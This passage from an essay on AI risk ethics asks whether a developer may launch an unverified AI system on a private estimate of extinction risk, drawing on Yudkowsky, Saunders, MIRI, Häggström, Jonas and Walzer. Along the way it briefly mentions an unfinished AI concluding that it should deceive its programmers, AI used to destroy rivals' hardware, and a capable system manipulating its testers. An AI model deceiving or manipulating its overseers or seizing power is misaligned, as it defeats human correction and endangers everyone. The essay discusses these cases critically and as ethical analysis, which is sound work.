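Ladish also worried about the opposite danger. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that constantly hearing from Yudkowsky that every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. He thought too few people were trying to come up with good plans, and that this was a bigger problem than the few who might come up with dangerous ones.

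Christiano is far more hopeful than Yudkowsky but also rejects betting on one convenient assumption, so this position doesn't depend on thinking that doom is nearly certain. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he recommends trying to raise the log odds of success in general, as a more robust way to benefit from lucky breaks.

### Rules for people who may be wrong

Yudkowsky had an older reason to distrust such plans, which does not depend on their chance of success. In October 2008 he wrote two essays about acts that people should avoid even when they seem right. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* starts from a theory about why revolutionaries often sincerely believe they would rule better than the people in power, then rule for their own benefit once they win. Yudkowsky suggests that humans evolved this tendency because ancestors who seized power left more descendants. If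 so, a person's feeling that everyone would be better off if he took over is weak evidence that they would be.

A person's belief that seizing power would benefit everyone can be weak evidence that it would. Suppose, hypothetically, that it would benefit everyone in 2 percent of the cases where somebody could do it. Suppose also that people recognize 95 percent of those cases, but see a benefit in 30 percent of the cases where there is none. Someone who sees a benefit is then right only about 6 percent of the time.

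Yudkowsky therefore proposes a rule that sounds like a contradiction: anyone who cares about the tribe should refuse to take power by cheating, even when the tribe would gain. He doesn't limit the rule to cases where the tribe would only seem to gain, because everyone who wants power would claim that the gain was real in their case. The rule is still meant to produce good results, but it is for people who know that their judgment is unreliable, and he would not impose it on a society of AIs that estimated consequences accurately. One commenter compared this with the views of Hare, the philosopher who discussed nuclear threats. Hare thought ordinary people should mostly follow moral rules, and reserved case-by-case calculation for an ideally informed being he called an archangel.

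A company that used its AI to destroy every rival's hardware would be seizing power, whatever it planned to do next. Its leaders would also be unusually likely to believe they were the right people to do it.

In the second essay, Yudkowsky calls such rules ethical injunctions and explains them using the example of an AI that its programmers haven't finished. If the AI concludes that it should deceive them, something has probably gone wrong with its goals. Yudkowsky would want it to shut down at once, without checking whether deception was best in this case, because the same fault could corrupt the check. He thinks people need injunctions for similar reasons. Their motives may distort their reasoning, and some kinds of action occasionally end in disaster for reasons they hadn't considered.

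One could object that a team aware of these dangers can include them in its calculation, but doing so gives a similar answer for the gamble. The 5 percent plan already requires the team to be more than 90 percent sure of the pessimist's analysis, and a team that would control the world if it succeeded should doubt that it can honestly be that confident. Yudkowsky would add that the team should settle this beforehand, because the worst time to decide whether it is wiser than its rules is when it is tempted to break them.

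But Yudkowsky does not treat the rules as absolute. His hardest case is from 1944, when Norwegian saboteurs boarded a ferry to sink its cargo of heavy water, which Germany needed for nuclear research. A watchman found them and let them stay because he believed they were fleeing the Gestapo. They didn't warn him, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway, yet he says he can't say a word against what they did. If fear of a German bomb could excuse killing innocent people, a developer who fears extinction will want the same exception.

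### Saunders's principles

William Saunders heard a version of the gamble discussed at OpenAI, where he worked on alignment for three years. Saunders (2024) recounts in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the company was drafting a framework for measuring how dangerous its models were. The highest level, "Critical", covered systems that might endanger humanity as a whole, and the first draft did not rule out releasing them. When this came up, a senior executive asked something like whether Saunders couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to deploy such a system.

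Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing systems at the two highest levels unless it could first reduce the danger, and the company did. But the question led Saunders to look for principles that would still work if he were mistaken, manipulated or influenced by the people around him. He asked which principles would have guided him well on the Manhattan Project, whether or not Germany was about to get the bomb.

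One of his principles is to impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but ten times might be if the developers were confident that their estimates weren't off by a factor of ten. The 5 percent plan falls well short of this standard even at a default risk of 99 percent. If the two chances are independent, the launch has a 4.95 percent chance of saving a world that would otherwise have been lost (0.05 × 0.99) and a 0.95 percent chance of destroying one that would have survived (0.95 × 0.01). The benefit is about 5.2 times the harm, and reaching ten times would require a default risk of about 99.5 percent.

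A safety margin can't stop someone whose estimate of default risk is extreme enough. Saunders also asks for good evidence, and he ranks the kinds developers might have. The strongest is a mathematical proof that the system is safe, which he considers impossible for AI. Extensive tests that try and fail to bring out dangerous abilities rank well below that, and "vibes", the impression, after limited use, that a system is fine, rank last. He wants the case for the benefits to be about as rigorous as the case for the risks, with independent reviewers checking both. A team that tests its system thoroughly but only guesses that everyone will otherwise die doesn't meet that standard.

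His other principles concern races. Developers should write down in advance when they would stop, and keep checking whether their rivals are really close, so that they don't "race their own shadow". They should also seriously try alternatives such as diplomacy, because negotiation can't succeed if a team assumes it will fail and never tries it. Someone who can no longer uphold these principles should usually leave, as Saunders eventually did.

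Saunders says he fears the consequences of acting more than those of not acting, which he considers appropriate when a failure would be unrecoverable. An extreme pessimist would reply that inaction is unrecoverable too. Saunders has no rule that fully answers this and doesn't claim to have one, since he expects that developers will have to weigh an AI's dangers against its benefits, including any reduction in other risks. But his principles make it much harder for a team to act on a private belief that nothing else will work.

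### How MIRI came to favor a halt

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It began a new research push in 2017, but in 2020 Soares judged that the push had largely failed. Over the next two years MIRI searched for a better plan.

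MIRI made policy and communications its priorities mostly because outsiders responded better than it had expected. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI had previously placed much more hope in using an aligned AI to stop the spread of dangerous ones than in a treaty. In 2023 it lost further hope in alignment research, while politicians and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than before. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* states its aim as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

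In the strategy update, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that these policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. This reasoning is much like the case for the gamble, yet it can lead to a very cautious plan. A treaty campaign is cautious because its failure would leave the world roughly where it was before, while a failed AI launch would end it.

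MIRI staff also moved away from pivotal acts. One of them wrote in a LessWrong discussion that he no longer thought pivotal acts performed by AI were the best path, because alignment wasn't tractable enough for humanity to rely on it. He now preferred international agreements to ban dangerous technology, along with research to make people better able to handle it. When someone suggested trying consensual methods first and considering others only if those failed, he asked how anyone would know they had failed, since it would probably be too late by the time everyone was sure. He also said that if he thought a pivotal act was humanity's last hope, he would want to know when it was acceptable to start preparing one. He objected to pivotal acts because of the odds of success, so he might change his mind if those odds improved.

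Yudkowsky and Soares brought the case for a halt to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. MIRI now says on its website that its efforts failed to prevent the emergency, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until somebody solves alignment. In December 2025, MIRI (2025) described its governance work as figuring out how to halt superintelligence, from broad plans to small details. A year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away 1,000 electronic copies to celebrate "still being alive and fighting", which is a more hopeful phrase than dying with dignity.

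The treaty they want is still far off. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their draft would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also thought the political will did not yet exist. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, presents the draft as a starting point for a world whose leaders have already accepted the danger.

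### The risks of enforcing a halt

A halt would also need enforcement. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the book's online supplement, accepts that treaty members might have to use military force against a country that insisted on building superintelligence. It says that if that country escalated, even a war could be justified to save the human race.

High estimates of default risk also make desperate gambles easier to justify. Suppose an airstrike on a rogue data center has a 20 percent chance of starting a war that kills two billion people. That is 400 million expected deaths, or 5 percent of a population of eight billion. Counting only people now alive, the strike is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 5 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 4 percent could never justify it, but someone who thinks the data center would probably kill everyone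 could do so easily, and could accept a much greater chance of war. Such a strike would usually be preventive, because it would rest on a forecast of what the data center might produce.

Enforcement still differs from the gamble. It doesn't depend on an unverified AI doing what its makers intend, and most wars would leave survivors. The treaty's members could announce the rule beforehand and might never have to use force. The supplement argues that leaders who understood the danger would want to join, because they don't want to die either. It points out that even North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons, has not used them.

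That reassurance depends on leaders agreeing about the risk. The supplement concedes that a country might go ahead if it thought AI had a 95 percent chance of bringing it great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Many experts put the risk at 5 percent or lower, so some governments may well see the odds this way. Shared fear would not stop those governments, so the treaty's members would have to deter them by threatening force and be willing to use it.

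### What happens after a halt

MIRI does not want the halt to last forever. Its 2024 update says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Somebody will eventually have to decide that a system is safe enough, and they will still get only one try with the first system able to overpower its operators. Bourgon acknowledged that regulators might have trouble recognizing when that point had come.

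To get around this, Soares has suggested that researchers stop trying to build AI from scratch and instead improve human intelligence or copy human brains onto computers, then leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Bourgon thought this would carry far lower risks and make success much easier to recognize. But one reader of the update on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that copying brains was many decades away. Another feared that even the kindest person, running at enormous speed for what felt like millions of years, might destroy everyone by accident.

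A halt therefore postpones a dangerous step in the hope of better odds. Suppose a treaty has a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, with fatal results, and a launch after 50 years of research would have an 80 percent chance of success. The treaty would have a 36 percent chance of lasting that long, so the overall chance of success would be about 29 percent. For someone who puts the default risk without a treaty at 99 percent, pursuing the treaty offers better odds than launching the 5 percent plan now, provided the treaty has more than about a one-in-seven chance of coming into force.

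MIRI's leaders might not give it even that chance, since they called their policy efforts very unlikely to succeed. They can consistently refuse the launch because they are pessimistic about every developer's ability to align AI, and would put the launch's chance of success far below 5 percent. A developer that shares their pessimism about policy but trusts its own system lacks this reason to refuse.

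## Who may stake everyone's survival on a private estimate

Such a developer might estimate the odds correctly and still have no right to act on them. Whether a gamble is wise depends on the chances of survival with and without it, but a group's right to take it also depends on who bears the risk, what those people have agreed to, and where the group gets its authority. A private company taking this gamble is like a surgeon whose patient is everyone alive. Even a surgeon who correctly judges that an operation is a patient's best hope may not operate if the patient refuses.

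### Eight billion passengers

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in the back of a taxi. A bridge ahead has begun to rise for a ship, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Unlike the driver, AI companies release ever more capable systems without asking the billions of people whose lives they may be risking. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that risk, which Häggström considers a reason for more restraint.

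An extreme pessimist would describe a different taxi. The driver believes the bridge is already collapsing under the car and wants to swerve into the canal, which would give the family a 5 percent chance of surviving. Most of the passengers look out and see a sound bridge. If the driver is right, they should want him to swerve, but he would be risking their lives on a belief that most of them reject.

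Few of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk near the 95 percent that would justify the 5 percent plan, and neither did the typical member of the more worried audience at Harvard. Most of these people would therefore disagree with the developers and reject the launch, even if they trusted the company's estimate of its own system.

The company could not realistically ask everyone for permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if actual consent were required, any resident of a town could stop anyone else from driving there. Häggström accepts that individual vetoes would end most technological progress, and that anything weaker is not informed consent in the medical sense. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks no country has come close to this.

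Aaronson said he would accept up to a 2 percent risk of human extinction, a limit he called his Faust parameter, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström points out that a company that applied such a limit to one release could apply it to the next, and so could its rivals. After 35 releases at 2 percent each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. Aaronson also set this limit only for himself, and it does not commit anyone else.

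### Hansson's test for imposing a risk

If universal consent is impossible, some other condition must determine when one person may put another at risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a presumption that nobody may do so and asks what could override it. He does not think a greater total benefit is enough, because a factory could then poison its neighbors whenever the rest of the country gained more than they lost. Requiring each risk to benefit everyone exposed to it would be too strict. It would stop nearly all traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's drive. Hansson instead requires the risk to be part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to each exposed person's advantage. A pedestrian can accept the risk from strangers' cars because the same rules let her drive.

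Unlike the factory, the launch is meant to save the same people it might kill, but not all of them would gain from it. Suppose the default catastrophe is one year away and 99 percent likely. Someone who would otherwise live another 60 years can expect 3 years from the 5 percent plan, compared with about 1.6 from waiting. Someone with five years left can expect three months from the plan and about a year from waiting. Only people with more than about 25 years left would gain. If the catastrophe is ten years away, nobody now alive would gain, unless success would also greatly lengthen lives, as Bostrom supposes. Many older people might want the launch anyway for their grandchildren's sake, but only they may decide to make that sacrifice.

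The launch is harder to justify on grounds of fairness. A company that claims the right to launch on its own estimate should grant the same right to every developer that is equally convinced. Because of the unilateralist's curse, granting that right would endanger everyone, including the company. If the company claimed the right only for itself, it would have to explain why its estimate should count for more than everyone else's.

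The company might reply that people would agree if they knew what it knows, and this is partly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes pessimism, which concerns what a person believes, from caution, which concerns how she chooses. A very cautious person tries to make the worst outcome as unlikely as possible. If she believed both of the company's figures, and cared only about whether humanity survived, she would launch. People would therefore have to share the company's beliefs to agree, but they wouldn't have to be reckless. However, this means that hypothetical consent adds no separate justification, because anyone who doubts the estimate has the same reason to doubt that people would consent.

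### Jonas's rule when everything is already at stake

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* for a much stricter rule, that nobody may ever make humanity's existence the stake in a bet. *Hans Jonas and Responsibility* (2026) explains that, in his view, people must act in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life", and each generation is only a trustee of the human future, with no right to risk it for its own benefit. This seems to imply that even a unanimous vote of everyone alive could not permit such a bet, since the living can't give away what they hold in trust.

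The rule clearly forbids a company from risking extinction for profit or to give its customers longer lives. It is harder to apply to developers who believe humanity's survival is already at risk. If it forbids every option that might end in extinction, it forbids both launching and waiting, so it can't guide their choice. If it means that people should choose the option with the best chance of survival, it becomes the break-even rule, and the decision again depends on the developers' own estimate of the risk.

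The rule could also mean that nobody may personally gamble with everyone's survival. A developer would then have to hold back even if everyone were otherwise certain to die, which seems perverse. A trustee who lets a house burn down because the only way to save it is risky has looked after it badly. But this reading applies first to the race that creates the default risk, and a company in the race can stop adding to that risk without gambling with anyone's life.

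Jonas also gave forecasts of disaster priority over forecasts of success, which is usually a reason to leave a dangerous technology alone. In the gamble, the company forecasts disaster if it waits and its critics forecast disaster if it launches, but the critics' forecast has more support. Even the company gives its launch a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, and few of its critics would call that too high. Hardly anyone else agrees that waiting is almost hopeless. So Jonas's rule still helps people who doubt that every option is equally desperate, and it fails only for those who are already sure of the company's estimate.

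### The duty of whoever is in position

Nobody has consented to the default either. Developers who race toward a catastrophe impose that risk on everyone, and a company that could stop them but waits for permission leaves everyone exposed to it. Acting without permission can be justified in an emergency, as when a passenger grabs the wheel because the driver has fainted.

Soares similarly argues that, without a competent worldwide collaboration, the task falls to whoever can prevent the disaster. He expects designing the future by committee to go badly, but agrees that a small group must not decide it either. He therefore wants the group to end the immediate danger and then pass the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. He opposes locking in even the values that most people hold today, and asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to fix their morals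 for all time.

He sees a moral hazard, since the people who save the world could then reshape it to suit themselves. He thinks they can deal with that, because once nobody is about to destroy the world, people will have time to work out a good process. He also expects anyone competent and sane enough to solve alignment will probably want to hand over control.

The gamblers can't use that last argument, because they have not solved alignment. If a 5 percent plan works, its developers may have been lucky, so their success is little evidence that they can be trusted with what comes next. The public might not trust them either. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that arrangements for cooperation last only while people accept them, and that bypassing public deliberation erodes that acceptance. People who learned that a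 company had risked their lives without telling them would have good reason to reject the process it set up afterward.

Soares is also mainly concerned with who holds power after a successful launch. Handing over that power does nothing for the people who die if the launch fails, and the company itself puts the chance of failure at 19 in 20. His distrust of committees is less relevant here, because even if a committee can't design a civilization, refusing permission for one launch is a much smaller job.

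Grabbing the wheel from a driver who has fainted is easier to justify than deploying a risky AI system because the default risk seems worse. Everyone in the car can see that the driver has fainted, whereas the developers are acting on their own estimate of the danger.

### Supreme emergency

The political theorist Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, asks when a danger is so great that leaders may break a fundamental moral rule. His main example is Britain's decision in late 1940 to bomb German cities. British bombers could fly effectively only at night, and in 1941 only a third of those that attacked their targets dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. The campaign eventually killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. Walzer considers the deliberate killing of civilians a crime, but he thinks Britain could justify it from the summer of 1940 to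 the summer of 1942, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere and bombers were Britain's only means of attack.

He calls such a situation a *supreme emergency*. The danger must be both imminent and of an extraordinary kind. Leaders often claim to be in a desperate position when they face only an ordinary defeat, as Germany's did in 1917. They must also take the best advice they can find, look for alternatives, and make sure their sense of danger is not "hysterical or self-serving". Even then they are making a wager, because winning would not prove that the crime was necessary.

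Extinction is certainly grave enough, but imminence is harder to show because the pessimist has only a forecast, whereas in 1940 anyone could see that Germany had conquered France. The typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thinks an AI catastrophe by 2030 is very unlikely. A majority can be wrong about a danger, and Walzer does not require everyone to agree. But he tells readers to distrust what frightened people say about their enemies in wartime and to look for some firmer standard, which a private estimate that most specialists reject does not provide.

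Hansson gives an example of how the standard of proof rises with the stakes. A man who has carefully checked a revolver may say he knows it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse. Similarly, a researcher may be sure enough that AI will kill everyone to devote her career to preventing it, but not sure enough to launch a risky system. Better evidence could change this. If a rival's system had escaped and begun to seize power, the danger would be grave and close. But other people could see it too, so the estimate would no longer be private.

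Elsewhere in *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer sets a lower bar for striking first. A state may do so before an attack is imminent if its enemy clearly intends to injure it, the enemy is actively preparing, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. A reckless AI company might meet the last two conditions, but it almost certainly does not intend to kill everyone.

Walzer also allows only soldiers and statesmen who act for a whole community to break the rules. He denies that individuals may attack innocent people to save themselves, though he admits he finds it hard to explain why communities should have larger rights. A private company has no such standing. In a 2006 preface, he wrote that the case for the Iraq war worked only on optimistic assumptions about its cost, and that leaders were not morally allowed such optimism about risks they imposed on others. A developer who followed this principle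 would have to use pessimistic estimates for its own system as well as for everyone else's.

The philosopher Anne Schwenkenbecher extends the emergency exception to some other attacks on innocent people, but requires a public declaration as well as last resort and proportionality. A secret launch would fail the declaration requirement, no matter how well the developers had judged the danger.

### Accountability before and after

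Developers might earn the right to act if others could check their case and hold them responsible. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, proposed such rules for preventive war. A state that wanted to attack would first present its evidence to the United Nations Security Council and agree to let an impartial body judge the results afterward. If that body found the attack unjustified, the state would face penalties, and it could put assets in escrow beforehand to guarantee payment. States that had wrongly blocked an attack would also face penalties. A state that failed to persuade the Council could appeal to a coalition of democracies, which would have its own checks.

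A developer under similar rules would have to state its estimates of the default risk and its chance of success, specify the outcomes and period they cover, and let outsiders challenge both estimates. But the review afterward would mostly fail.

| Outcome | Who could review the decision | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The launch succeeds | Survivors, but the developer now has the most powerful AI in the world | Little about whether they would have survived anyway |
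| The launch fails and kills everyone | Nobody | Nothing |
| Nobody launches and the world survives | Everyone | Whether the developer's shorter-term forecasts were right |
| Nobody launches and everyone dies | Nobody | Nothing |

Escrow would not help much, because a penalty deters only people who expect to be alive to pay it. Nearly all the accountability would have to come before the launch. For example, reviewers could ask the developer to predict when its rivals will finish their systems, and give its other estimates less weight if those predictions turned out to be wrong.

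Disclosure would let others find mistakes in the company's reasoning, but it could also provoke rivals or a government to act first. If the company says nothing, nobody can object until it is too late. The company could avoid part of this problem by publishing its rules for a launch, including who would have to agree, years before it has anything to launch. Rules that allow a desperate launch would still alarm its rivals, who would find a believable promise never to launch alone reassuring.

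Outside review could keep the details confidential, provided the reviewers had full access and the power to refuse a launch. They still could not verify the system, and Häggström warns that a capable one might manipulate the people testing it. But they could examine the argument for the default risk and look for alternatives to a launch without switching anything on, and an outside opinion would help most with those two tasks.

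A month's review would lower the plan's overall chance of success only slightly, from 5 percent to about 4.8 percent, if a default risk of 99 percent builds up evenly over ten years. If the risk builds up over only five years, the chance falls to about 4.6 percent. That is a small loss to accept for a chance to catch a fatal mistake. A developer who says it can't spare a month must believe that the danger, or the loss of its chance to act, is only weeks away, and would need evidence of that. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that delay can do harm. Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then it was harder to stop.

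Government authorization would add legal authority, which a company and its chosen reviewers lack. The developer would have to give officials its evidence and accept a refusal. But the United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, and its government can't consent for the rest. Its officials might also want to beat a foreign rival. If they approved the launch in secret, their own voters could not object.

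The Manhattan Project is a precedent for official secrecy about a risk to everyone. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work highly desirable. Häggström presents this as a doubt that the project overrode, but his own reference dates the report to 1946, so nobody could have ignored its last sentence before the test. Still, the project had a government's full authority, and the public knew nothing about the bomb, let alone the chance that it might kill everyone.

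### Why a poll is not consent

A developer without any of these approvals might appeal to public opinion. Häggström cites press reports of polls from 2023 and 2025 as signs that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. These people have not asked an AI company to launch an unverified system, but a desperate developer could still take their fear as a mandate to do something.

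Poll respondents who say AI is moving too fast have not said what anyone should do about it. A pollster could ask directly about the gamble: "If AI were almost certain to kill everyone within ten years, should a company switch on an unverified system with a 5 percent chance of preventing this?" Many people might say yes, but they would be accepting the premise for the sake of argument, and the dispute is about whether that premise is true.

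Leaders can also misjudge what the public wants, and people can misunderstand the policy they support. Churchill claimed that if Londoners could vote on an agreement to stop bombing cities, an overwhelming majority would reject it. But in a 1941 poll that Walzer cites, only 45 percent of people in central London wanted reprisal raids against Germany, compared with about three-quarters in rural areas that bombs had barely touched. Other surveys found that as late as 1944, most Britons believed their bombers aimed only at military targets, so any support they gave the bombing was for a policy different from the actual one.

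Even a well-worded poll of well-informed people would not amount to consent. Respondents can't waive everyone else's rights, and they can't withdraw their agreement once the system is running. The elections that Häggström wants would be better because, unlike a poll, they can stop a launch, though they too would leave out children, future generations and the citizens of other countries.
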